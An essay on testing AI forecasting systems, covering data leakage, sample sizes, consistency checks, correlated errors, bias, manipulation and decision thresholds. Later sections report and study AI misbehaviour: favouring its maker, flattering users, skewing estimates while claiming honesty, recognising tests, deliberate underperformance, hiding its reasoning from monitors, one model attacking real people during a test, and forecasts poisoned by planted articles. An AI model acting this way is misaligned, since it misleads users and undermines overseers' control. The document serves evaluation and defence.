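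Liptay and colleagues avoided this problem by saving about 10,000 web pages for each question in October 2025, before the outcomes were known, and having the agents search only those pages. But saved pages can't stop leakage from training data. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, still seemed to have information that nobody could have had in October.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions. The models did much better on questions that had resolved before their training data ended. Instructing them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap, and only a third of it in politics and geopolitics.

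The remaining gap might have meant that the later questions were harder, so the team compared two models on questions from late 2024, which fell before the end of DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but after the end of GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better), although it was slightly worse on questions that neither model could have seen. Reading the models' rationales would not have exposed the problem. The models trained for step-by-step reasoning had the largest gaps, yet almost 99% of their rationales mentioned nothing from after the cutoff.

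A faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a forecaster's score. Suppose a model would forecast 40% without leaked information, and the event happened. Its squared error would be 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

Many testers check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training data ended. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training data ended, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, a pattern that testers usually take as a sign of leakage. This happened because the models' training data was more useful for predicting the months just after it ended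 than later ones. Zhang and Stadie also proved that testers can't separate this effect from leakage using scores alone, however many questions there are, so they need another comparison, such as a similar model whose training data ended earlier.

Most funders will find it easier to use questions that opened after the model's release, because the official end date of its training data is only approximate. They can use backtests to choose between set-ups, then test the best one live on versions of the questions that resolve in three or six months before relying on it.

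### Use enough questions

Liptay and colleagues ran one set-up twice on 1,417 questions, changing only the model, from Gemini 3.0 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Brier score improved from 0.138 to 0.129. The 95% interval for this gain of 0.009 ran from 0.002 to 0.016, or about 0.007 either way. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so with 50 questions it would be about

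0.007 × √(1,417 / 50) = 0.037.

The interval for the same gain would then run from −0.028 to 0.046, so a tester could not tell whether the new model was better or worse.

| Questions | Uncertainty either way |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.037 |
| 200 | 0.019 |
| 500 | 0.012 |
| 1,417 | 0.007 |
| 5,000 | 0.004 |

Even 1,417 questions were slightly too few. If the true gain is 0.009, a tester needs about 1,750 to have an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero.

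A test of 50 questions can expose a badly broken system, such as one that scores 0.25 where good ones score 0.13, but it can't rank good systems. Liptay and colleagues compared four leading agents, and 50 questions would not reliably detect even the 0.033 gap between the best and the worst of them.

Comparing many systems makes luck a bigger problem. If 20 equally good systems each answer 50 questions, and their luck is independent, the top system's score will beat the average by about 0.025. A buyer who picks that system should expect its score to get worse afterwards. Testing the winner on new questions will give a fairer estimate.

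The questions should also not all depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 that treats one side's victory in the 2024 US election as certain and answers every question about 2025 accordingly. It has roughly an even chance of being right about the election, and if it is, it will probably score better than an honest forecaster that allows for both results. Questions about AI policy can also depend on a single election or accident, so it is better to spread a test over several separate periods than to ask everything at once.

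### Check consistency where no outcome will arrive soon

Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet, but a tester can check whether it contradicts the system's other forecasts. For the treaty between the US and China, the basic checks are:

- The chances of a treaty by 2040 and of no treaty by 2040 should add up to 100%.
- A treaty with inspections can't be more likely than a treaty of any kind.
- A treaty by 2035 can't be more likely than a treaty by 2040.
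- The chance that talks open, multiplied by the chance of a treaty if they do, should equal the chance of both.

Each question should go to the system in a separate session. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models gave very consistent probabilities to the possible outcomes of a single event, but consistency is easier when a model is given all the outcomes together and can make their probabilities add up.

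In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured how well ten such checks predicted accuracy on two sets of questions, one from forecasting sites and one that a model had written from news articles. The check on conditional probabilities, the last in the list above, was the best predictor. Its violations had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on the first set and 0.71 on the second, so less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The check on opposites had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, which makes it a poor guide on its own.

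Some of this correlation arises because better models tend to be better at everything. But errors on a general exam correlated with the same Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional check seems to measure something more specific. The team tested only a few models, all from 2024 or earlier.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a similar link between consistency and accuracy in 15 models that forecast share prices. They measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. For example, one forecast gave 40% and 38% to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 82% to the two ranges combined. A bettor who bought the two parts and sold the whole would profit whatever happened. Inconsistency varied about a hundredfold between models, and the ranking by consistency nearly matched the ranking by accuracy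 (a rank correlation of 0.91). Irrelevant details in the prompt could make inconsistency ten times worse, so a tester should use the wording the system will receive in practice.

A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate, though. One that is certain every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. Making a forecaster consistent can also improve its accuracy only slightly. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) adjusted the probabilities from a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 to the nearest consistent set, which improved its Brier score by only 2.8%. Having a second model read the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts and then revise them improved the score by 9.3%.

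If a system gives 30% to a treaty and 90% to no treaty, reading both rationales to find out which one missed something is more useful than rescaling the two figures to add up to 100%, which achieves little. A buyer should also ask whether the system already reconciles related forecasts, as FutureSearch's does. If it does, passing consistency checks is weaker evidence of accuracy.

### Compare with cheap rivals

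Anyone thinking of relying on a forecaster should find out how much it improves on the base rate, not just on the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. In the Polymarket test, giving every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions that resolved yes, scored 0.216. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is only 11% to 15% better, and the smallest model, Qwen 7B, did worse than the constant forecast. This comparison is a little harsh, since nobody knows the exact share in advance and the models would probably have done better with web search.

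Where a liquid market exists, its price is harder to beat. On 1,610 forecasts for such markets, the market price did better than Alur and colleagues' system, scoring 0.111 to the system's 0.126. A combination of the two did better than either, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price did not reflect. Testing whether adding the forecaster improves on the price alone is more useful than testing which of the two is more accurate. The tester should hide the price from the forecaster, which may otherwise copy it.

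For a quantity such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue, a trend line is a simple baseline. The tester extends the recent trend to the forecast date, using a logarithmic scale if growth has been exponential, and compares the trend line's errors with the forecaster's. The tester has to choose the trend line before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough starting dates will always find a line that fits.

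### Measure shared errors

A decision-maker who asks five systems and gets five similar answers may feel reassured. How much reassurance is justified depends on whether the systems tend to make the same mistakes. If n forecasters have equally large errors, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the random error in their average is as large as it would be for

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. For five models with a correlation of 0.8, that is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2. Adding more models barely helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/r, which here is 1.25.

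Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured the correlations between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions. They ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably memorised made almost no difference. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared bias.

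In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to copies of one small model that bet against each other on a quiz about common misconceptions. Going from five copies to 40 did not improve the answers. Models from different families shared fewer errors.

| Forecasters | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent forecasters |
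| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 companies' models (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 10 copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 10 small models from different families (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 10 people, at a typical correlation | 0.20 | 3.6 |

The quiz had known answers, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasting. The correlations between the models' forecast errors overstate how many avoidable mistakes the models share. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) points out that models may agree more than expected just because some questions are hard for everyone. Chance in the events has a similar effect. Two perfect forecasters who both give an event a 30% probability will have the same error whatever happens, although neither has made a mistake. The human figures also come from different questions, which may explain part of the contrast between models and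 people.

A more direct check is to see whether averaging the systems' forecasts improves the score. In Liptay and colleagues' test, the average of four agents' forecasts scored 0.125, while the best single agent scored 0.130 (lower is better). The improvement is much smaller than one might expect from four independent forecasts. A funder can run the same check on its own test questions, and can look separately at the ones that every system got badly wrong. If these have something in common, such as a reliance on company announcements, then agreement between the systems is little evidence that they are right on similar questions, and a person with different sources would be a better second opinion than another model.

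The formula also applies to the test questions. If the results on 50 questions have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, they carry about as much information as eight or nine independent results.

### Record the version and retest after each update

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. The newer Gemini model scored 0.009 better than its predecessor, while in the Polymarket test Claude Opus 4.6 scored worse than Claude Opus 4.1 by the same amount. The two tests used different methods, but together they show that a buyer can't assume an update will help. The buyer should therefore log each forecast with its date, the exact model version, the prompt, the settings and the search tools. If the vendor won't say which model is running, the buyer can't tell which test results apply.

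Questions that worked for testing one version of a model may be useless for the next, because the new version's training data may include the answers. This seems to have happened with Claude Opus 4.7. The tester needs a steady supply of new questions, and should run both versions on them for as long as the vendor offers the old one.

Few users have the thousand or more questions needed to detect a small loss of accuracy. But they can give the old and new versions the same 50 open questions and check whether the forecasts have changed, without waiting for any outcomes. Some change is normal because forecasts vary between runs. On 200 difficult questions, repeated runs of one Claude Opus 4.6 agent had a typical standard deviation of eight percentage points, so two runs could easily differ by ten points on the same question. But an average shift of ten points in one direction across all 50 questions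 would be far too large for this variation to explain. If that happens, the user should read the rationales and find the cause before relying on the new version.

### Long-term, one-off questions

None of these tests can show that a 1% forecast for a US–China treaty by 2040 is right. Live questions about early steps, such as whether formal talks will open next year, can show whether a system forecasts current politics well, but not how much of that skill carries over to forecasts 15 years ahead.

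Even the outcome will be little help in choosing between forecasters. Suppose one system puts the probability of a treaty by 2040 at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If no treaty is signed by then, the evidence favours the first by only 1.1 to 1, because it gave that outcome a 99% probability and the second gave it 90%. A signed treaty would favour the second by 10 to 1, but the funder would have had to decide long before then.

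In the meantime, consistency checks can rule out some forecasts, such as a 3% chance that an event happens by 2035 and a 2% chance that it happens by 2040. They can't show whether a system that gives 1% and 2% for those dates is more accurate than one that gives 10% and 20%, because both pairs are consistent.

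## Who can bias or manipulate the forecast

A forecaster can pass all of these tests and still mislead on the one question whose forecast someone wants to distort. Suppose someone lowers one forecast in a set of 200 by 30 percentage points. If that forecast was well calibrated, the expected Brier score for the set worsens by 0.3² / 200, or about 0.0005, which is far too small a change for a test of 200 questions to detect. The distortion might come from the company that made the model, an outsider who plants evidence, the person who chooses the question, or perhaps the model itself.

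### Models from interested companies

A licensing law would regulate the companies that make the best models. Hiring an independent forecasting company doesn't avoid this conflict of interest, because its scaffold usually runs on one of those models. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* points out that developers have an incentive to train away any concerns their models might have about AI development. The essay gives no example of a company doing this, but in related work, researchers have measured how models treat bad news about their makers.

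In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which model had written it. A company's models counted as partial only if they treated their maker more favourably than its rivals, after allowing for how other companies' models treated the same stories. On a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means complete favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear partiality.

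One of the stories was about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data. Asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, a DeepSeek model answered no, because regulation should follow evidence and not "competitive panic". That view is defensible, and nobody could tell from this answer alone whether bias had produced it, because the favouritism shows up only when many answers are compared.

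The experiment can't show what caused the favouritism. A company might have trained its models to be loyal on purpose or by accident, for instance by training them on employees' writing. At each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest and most capable model showed the least. Those models may really be less biased, or they may have been better at recognising a test.

A favourable tone does not necessarily mean a biased probability. To test probabilities directly, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked six models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. In most versions of the question, the user mentioned a possible investment in one of six AI companies. The Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic, their maker. The GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against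 Google, its maker.

The models might reasonably have taken the question to be partly about the company's own prospects, so the team also asked for the chance that any company would reach human-level AI using language models, and named a company only in a tag on a quoted social media post. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave more favourable answers when the tag named Anthropic. The biases were often small, and the team developed most of its tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

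Bias can also affect which evidence a model picks. In another test, a user was deciding whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one and asked only for relevant research. Some of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can make dull jobs more meaningful. It cited the paper in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. A forecaster that selected sources this way could produce a biased forecast even if every citation were accurate.

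Reading a model's rationale is a weak defence against biased forecasts. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate passed a threshold. An unbiased model would give an estimate that helped the good cause about half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time. In one run, where an answer below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 revised its estimate from 54 million to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. Its reasoning repeatedly described these figures as honest.

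A better check is to change only the company's name and see whether the forecast moves. With the eight-point variation between runs that Liptay and colleagues measured, a user would need about 110 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap. At $2 to $5 a run, that would cost between $440 and $1,100, which is reasonable before a large decision but not for every small grant. The check works only when the true answer doesn't depend on the name. Two companies may really differ in how likely they are to lose their model weights, so for such a question the user should compare forecasts from several makers' models.

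Removing the biasing information works better than asking the model to be fair. In one test, AI agents graded answers labelled with the names of different models. Telling the agents to load only the data needed for a fair assessment removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the questions and answers, without the names, removed it from both. Someone requesting a forecast can likewise leave out who is asking, which result they want and what depends on it. The model's perceived identity may also bias the forecast. In 20 of 24 tests in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), two older models favoured the job candidate or product that matched their perceived identity.

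### Political lean and agreement with the user

Finke and Casper cite research by Buyl and colleagues in which differences between models' political answers partly matched differences between their makers' ideologies. Some of this match may come from the training data, but a company can also intervene directly. xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to Grok's instructions that made it refuse queries that brought up sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A forecaster with an instruction like that would miss part of the evidence, and readers couldn't detect the gap from its list of sources.

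Political lean is fairly easy to test, because elections and votes resolve often. Suppose a forecaster gives one party's bills an average 40% chance of passing but only 30% pass, while its forecasts for the other party's bills are accurate. With enough bills, that is good evidence of a lean, and the user can correct for it.

Models also tend to agree with the user, which is known as sycophancy. One likely cause is training that rewards answers people rate highly. According to Astral Codex Ten, a chatbot asked for its opinion may at worst infer the user's opinion from earlier chats and repeat it. Betley and colleagues tested a mild version, in which the model's estimate decided only whether the user or the user's friend would choose a charity. Claude models favoured the user, Gemini did so only slightly and GPT not at all. This is limited evidence about forecasting, but a campaigner who has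 spent months discussing a treaty with a chatbot should not ask that chatbot to estimate the treaty's chances.

A user can easily test for this by asking the question in three new sessions, once as a supporter of the treaty, once as an opponent and once with no stated view. If the supporter gets 6%, the opponent gets 1%, and the gap persists over repeated runs, the forecaster is responding to the user's opinion. The version with no stated view is then the one to use, provided the system has no memory of earlier conversations.

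### Planted evidence and thin markets

A forecaster that searches the open web can read something published to influence it. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with an attacker who published a fabricated news article. The attacker knew only the forecasting question and had no access to the model or its searches. Systems built like two leading commercial forecasters found the article in about 90% of runs. Their thorough searching, which normally improves a forecast, made them more exposed.

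The attack moved forecasts towards the attacker's preferred answer but barely changed average accuracy, because attackers are sometimes right. Suppose a forecaster would give 50% without interference, and an attacker moves the forecast ten points towards their preferred answer. The squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.16 if the attacker is right and rises to 0.36 if not. If the attacker is right half the time, the average error rises only from 0.25 to 0.26, so the manipulation is hard to detect from the score.

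Zhang also tested an attacker who published two articles with opposite conclusions to make the forecaster unsure. This tactic could suit a company that wants a regulator to wait, since an uncertain forecast may be enough to delay a decision.

The defences Zhang tested stopped small attacks but failed against larger ones. They also changed 29% of the forecaster's decisions when nobody had planted anything, and threw out 39% of the genuine news. One defence requires control over the collection of articles being searched, so a system that searches the open web can't use it.

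A manipulator can also bias a forecast by moving the prediction-market prices that the forecaster uses. Astral Codex Ten mentions that a skilled bettor can often put only a few thousand dollars into a market before the mispricing disappears. A manipulator might therefore need only a similar sum to move the price, at least until somebody bets against it. If a forecaster gives the market price a weight of 60% and a manipulator raises that price from 20% to 35%, the forecast rises by nine points. A model that copies the price, as GPT-4.5 nearly did on ForecastBench, would move by the full 15.

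The evidence for this route is indirect, since it combines findings about thin markets with findings about copying. However, Astral Codex Ten reports rare cases in which bettors threatened journalists to make them cover up information that would lose the bettors a bet. Such a cover-up would hide the information from a forecaster that relied on those journalists' articles, even if it never looked at a market.

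A large jump in the forecast after one new article is a warning sign, and so are several articles that trace back to the same unnamed source. The user can rerun the forecast without its most influential source, and again without market prices. If one article accounts for most of the change, a person should try to confirm its central claim with an official document or someone who was there.

Keeping the question private until the forecast is complete also helps, because Zhang's attacker needed to know the question. An agency that announces its questions months ahead gives attackers time to prepare. But privacy offers limited protection, since anyone can guess that a government considering a licensing law will ask whether the law would reduce incidents.

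### Whoever chooses the question

Someone can also steer a decision with accurate forecasts by choosing which questions to ask. Opponents of a licensing law might commission forecasts of how many developers would move abroad, how much small companies would pay and how long releases would be delayed. Even if every forecast were accurate, a legislator who read only these would learn nothing about the law's effect on incidents.

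Whoever chooses a forecast's deadline can make the same risk look small or large. Suppose the chance that thieves steal a company's model weights is 20% every year. The chance is then 1.8% over the next month and 67% over the next five years. Using honest forecasts from the same system, a company that wants to postpone security work could publish the one-month figure, and a firm that sells security could publish the five-year figure.

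People can also mislead readers by quoting a forecast without its definitions. Someone who wanted to play down AI progress could have quoted Mayland's 2% forecast for a Millennium Problem by 2027 without mentioning the two-year rule behind it.

A sponsor can also run the same question many times and publish only the forecast it prefers. If the runs have a standard deviation of eight points, the highest of ten will typically be about 12 points above the average, so a sponsor could report 42% when the typical forecast is 30%. A sponsor can also choose which date's forecast to publish. A forecast made the day after an AI accident may be accurate for that day, but if the sponsor has been running the question every week and releases only this one, readers will get a false idea of how stable the forecasts are.

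Harford observes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future. He quotes Carissa Véliz, author of a book on prediction and power, who argues that the only sure way to know where a person will be tomorrow is "to make them be there". An AI company could likewise forecast that some capability will arrive next year and then build it.

To guard against bias and manipulation, the sponsor should record the questions, the deadlines, the system version, the number of runs and the publication date before seeing any results, and then publish everything. Supporters and opponents of the decision should each write some of the questions. For an event that could happen at any time, the report should give the probability that it happens by each of several deadlines. If a sponsor won't disclose how many forecasts it commissioned, readers should assume they are seeing only a selection of them.

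### A forecaster with aims of its own

A model might also distort forecasts for its own ends. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that a future model could sabotage safety research if it had learned to preserve its own capabilities or those of its successors. A forecaster with that aim could answer thousands of election questions accurately but still understate how much a new monitoring system would reduce the risk of an incident.

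Scoring would do little to prevent false forecasts, because it penalises a forecaster only when a question resolves. A false forecast for 2040 would go unpenalised for 14 years. Some forecasts also lead people to make choices that prevent the question from ever resolving. Suppose a company asks what would happen with and without a new monitor for its AI agents. The forecaster gives a 60% chance that the monitor would delay the next product by six months, and a 2% chance of a serious incident within a year without it. The company drops the monitor, so nobody finds out whether the 60% was right. The question about incidents does resolve, but even if the true chance was 10%, the most likely result is a year without one, so the false forecast would probably look sound.

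Nobody has shown that a model skews its forecasts to weaken oversight of itself, but researchers have established several conditions that would make this possible or hard to notice.

Models often consider whether someone is testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in one set of tests before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues its intended goals. The model didn't necessarily believe this or behave differently as a result. Anthropic's own audit found internal signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Backtests usually look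 like tests, so a forecaster that behaved well only when it suspected it was being tested would do well in them.

Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to how they reach their answers. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these results, without writing out any steps GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Distorting a forecast might require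 hiding far less reasoning than that.

In at least one clear case, a model has also acted against people's interests during a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the cybersecurity task AISI had set it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So a model's good answers about oversight may not predict how it will act when its forecast affects a real decision.

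Deliberate underperformance is less well established. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a December 2025 AISI report, describes models that could underperform on purpose when prompted. AISI had no evidence at the time that any had tried it unprompted. But a model may bias a forecast without planning to. The Claude models in the bubble test presumably were not planning to help Anthropic, and a mild preference for less oversight could affect a probability in the same way.

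The most obvious warning sign would be a forecaster that is accurate on other topics but repeatedly predicts that restrictions on AI systems will be costly or useless. A company can check for this by asking questions about oversight that resolve soon, such as how many of next month's alerts human reviewers will uphold, and mixing them with routine questions so that they don't look like a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used a related approach in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placing models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and looking for sabotage of safety research. A simpler precaution is never to let a model provide the only forecast used to decide whether to monitor, restrict or replace it.

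### Whether competition would expose the bias

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that AI forecasters are less adversarial than prediction markets because they aren't after the user's money. He accepts that a company might bias its model, that a government might require a bias, or that one might slip in through the training data. As a remedy, he suggests that AIs that disagree could bet against each other. Users could then trust the one that wins the most money or take the market price. Because AI forecasts cost so little, hundreds of agents could bet on every question.

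A prediction market works well against a bias that differs between companies when the questions resolve soon. If one company's model consistently overrates its maker's products, rivals can profit by betting against it. Even without a market, a user could compare Claude's forecast about Anthropic with Gemini's.

Traders are much less likely to correct a wrong price on a long-term question. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the US and China sign a treaty to slow AI by the end of 2040, and it trades at three cents when the true chance is 1%. Someone who bets against the treaty has to set aside 97 cents for 14 years to make an expected profit of two cents. That is a total return of about 2%, so unless the market pays interest on the deposit, few people would bother. The price could stay at three times the true chance for years, even if every skilled forecaster knew it was wrong.

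Competition among bettors gives only partial protection against planted evidence. A bettor can profit by exposing a fake article, while a single forecaster may have no reason to check for one. But if hundreds of agents run on a few similar models and read the same article, they may all make the same mistake. Their bets would then move the price, and other forecasters would treat the price as independent confirmation.

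Alexander hopes that cheap forecasting will let anyone submit a question to a market. That would make it easier for a law's supporters to answer its opponents' one-sided list of questions with their own. But a legislator would still have to read both lists, and more accurate prices would not make up for a missing question.

Models from rival companies may also share a bias, which comparing their forecasts would not reveal. A rule requiring outside inspections would burden every leading AI company, so all of them have some reason to prefer models that doubt its benefits. Comparison would also fail if models came to share an aim of avoiding oversight. On such questions, agreement between Claude, GPT and Gemini is weak evidence that the forecast is unbiased, and at least one forecast should come from people who don't work for an AI company and haven't seen the models' answers.

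## From a probability to a choice

An accurate, unbiased forecast can still leave a company unsure whether to release its model, because the right choice depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as on the probability. For example, it makes sense to go ahead with a picnic despite a 1% chance of rain, but not to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing.

### The threshold rule

Meteorologists have a rule for deciding when to act on a forecast, which Roulston derives from the fable of the boy who cried wolf. If the villagers run to help, they lose work worth C, whether or not there is a wolf. If they stay at home and there is a wolf, they lose L. When the chance of a wolf is p, they lose pL on average by staying at home, so they should run when p is greater than C/L. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss from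 bad weather. A user should take it whenever the chance of bad weather is above 10%.

The villagers save the whole flock, but most precautions against AI risks remove only part of the danger. If acting removes a share r of the risk, it saves rpL on average, so it is worth the cost when

p > C/(rL).

A company might have to choose between releasing a finished model now and holding it back for more safety work. If a disaster would be 500 times as bad as the delay, and the delay would halve the risk of disaster, then delaying is the better choice when the risk from releasing now is above a threshold of 1/(0.5 × 500), or 0.4%.

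| Chance of disaster if released now | Expected loss, release now | Expected loss, delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.4% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 5.0 | 3.5 |

If the forecast is 0.2% and the true chance is 1%, the company releases the model when it should have waited. It avoids a loss of 1 from the delay but takes on 2.5 of extra expected loss.

The share r matters as much as the probability. If the safety work would remove only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 2%, and the company should release even if the probability is 1%. Estimating r requires a causal forecast, with the difficulties that involves.

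At such low thresholds, the forecaster's settings can determine the choice. FutureSearch's tool never reports less than 3% on yes-or-no questions, so it would put every model above the threshold, however safe. Recalibration can instead move a forecast below the threshold. The correction in the Bridgewater system turns 3% into about 0.24%, which changes the choice from delay to release.

The format of a request can also change the decision. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) tested a commercial decision service on 1,000 small puzzles whose probabilities can be calculated exactly, asking for each probability both as a yes-or-no event and as a choice between two options. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for declining to answer, so answering was worthwhile only if the probability of being right was above 90%. In one puzzle the true probability was 69%, but the service gave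 84% in the first format and 97% in the second. The first figure led to declining and the second to answering, which had an expected penalty of 0.31, compared with 0.10 for declining. The format changed the decision in about a third of the puzzles.

Averaging would not have helped in that case, because the mean of the two figures is 90.5%, just enough to justify answering. Chen and Li point out that averaging guarantees a better expected Brier score than picking one format at random, but not a better decision at every threshold. These were puzzles, not forecasts of real events, but a user with a fixed threshold can easily check whether two wordings of a question give probabilities on the same side of it.

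### What a leaderboard can certify

The gap between 0.2% and 1% decides whether the company should release its model, yet it barely affects a Brier score. A forecaster who says 0.2% when the true chance is 1% can expect a score that is worse by

(0.01 − 0.002)² = 0.000064.

That is the effect on the average even if the forecaster makes the same mistake on every question in the test. Using 1,417 questions, Liptay and colleagues detected a gain of 0.009 between two Gemini models, which is about 140 times that effect. They say their test can detect differences of 0.004, about 60 times the effect. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a newer version with 1,515 yes-or-no questions, still far too few to detect an effect this small.

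A result in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains this. A Brier score equals the average loss from using the forecasts to make decisions, with every threshold between 0% and 100% counting equally. Decisions with thresholds below 1% therefore get only 1% of the weight in the score. A leaderboard mostly measures how well the forecasts would serve people with thresholds nearer the middle, such as someone choosing a side in an even bet.

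A good Brier score also doesn't show that users can take the probabilities at face value. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, which presents a 2026 benchmark, points out that a forecaster that separates likely from unlikely events well can get a good score while being overconfident. Conversely, of the four agents that Liptay and colleagues compared, Grok's had the worst Brier score but the best calibration.

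Counting outcomes would be a better check on small probabilities. An evaluator could collect 500 unrelated questions on which a forecaster said 0.2%, such as whether a given prime minister will resign this week or a given large bank will fail this month. About one of the events should happen if the forecaster is right, and about five if the true chance is 1%. Four or more would be strong evidence against the forecaster, because that many would happen only about 2% of the time if its forecasts were right.

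A leaderboard with enough such questions could show that a system doesn't generally understate small risks, but that wouldn't validate a 0.2% forecast of an AI disaster. We have no list of 500 comparable releases to check that forecast against, and a system could be well calibrated on resignations and bank failures while missing whatever would cause the disaster.

It would be worse to wait for a disaster and then look up who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that if people check forecasts only after catastrophes, forecasters can do well by always predicting one. Someone who gave a 90% chance of an AI disaster every year would look wise the first time one happened, and nobody would count the safe models that companies had held back because of the earlier forecasts.

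### Scores that give small probabilities more weight

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. If a disaster happens, a forecaster that gave it a 1% chance scores 4.6 and one that gave it a 0.2% chance scores 6.2. Their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.996.

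Flores and colleagues show that the logarithmic score also averages losses over thresholds, but it gives a threshold of c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 0.4% gets about 63 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) therefore prefers this score for rare events with a large impact, such as a drought in the UK.

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, would drop the Brier score altogether. In one example, the true chance of an event is one in 1,000. One forecaster says the event is impossible and another says its chance is one in 400. The Brier score favours the first forecaster, which Jewson thinks is plainly wrong, because that forecaster has ruled out something that will eventually happen. The logarithmic score gives the first forecaster an infinite penalty when the event happens.

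Whether Jewson is right depends on the probability at which the user would act. If that threshold is one in 2,000, the true probability is high enough that the user should act, but only the second forecast would lead them to. If it is one in 300, the user shouldn't act, and neither forecast would lead them to. If it is one in 700, the user still shouldn't act, but the second forecast would lead them to. The logarithmic score is a better default for catastrophic risks because their thresholds are usually very low, but it isn't better for every user.

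It also doesn't remove the need for many questions. Saying 0.2% instead of 1% adds about 0.008 to the expected logarithmic score. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), a test with 202 questions could reliably detect differences no smaller than about 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the comparison. The test is still five to seven times too coarse to detect a gain of 0.008, though that is much better than 60 or 140 times.

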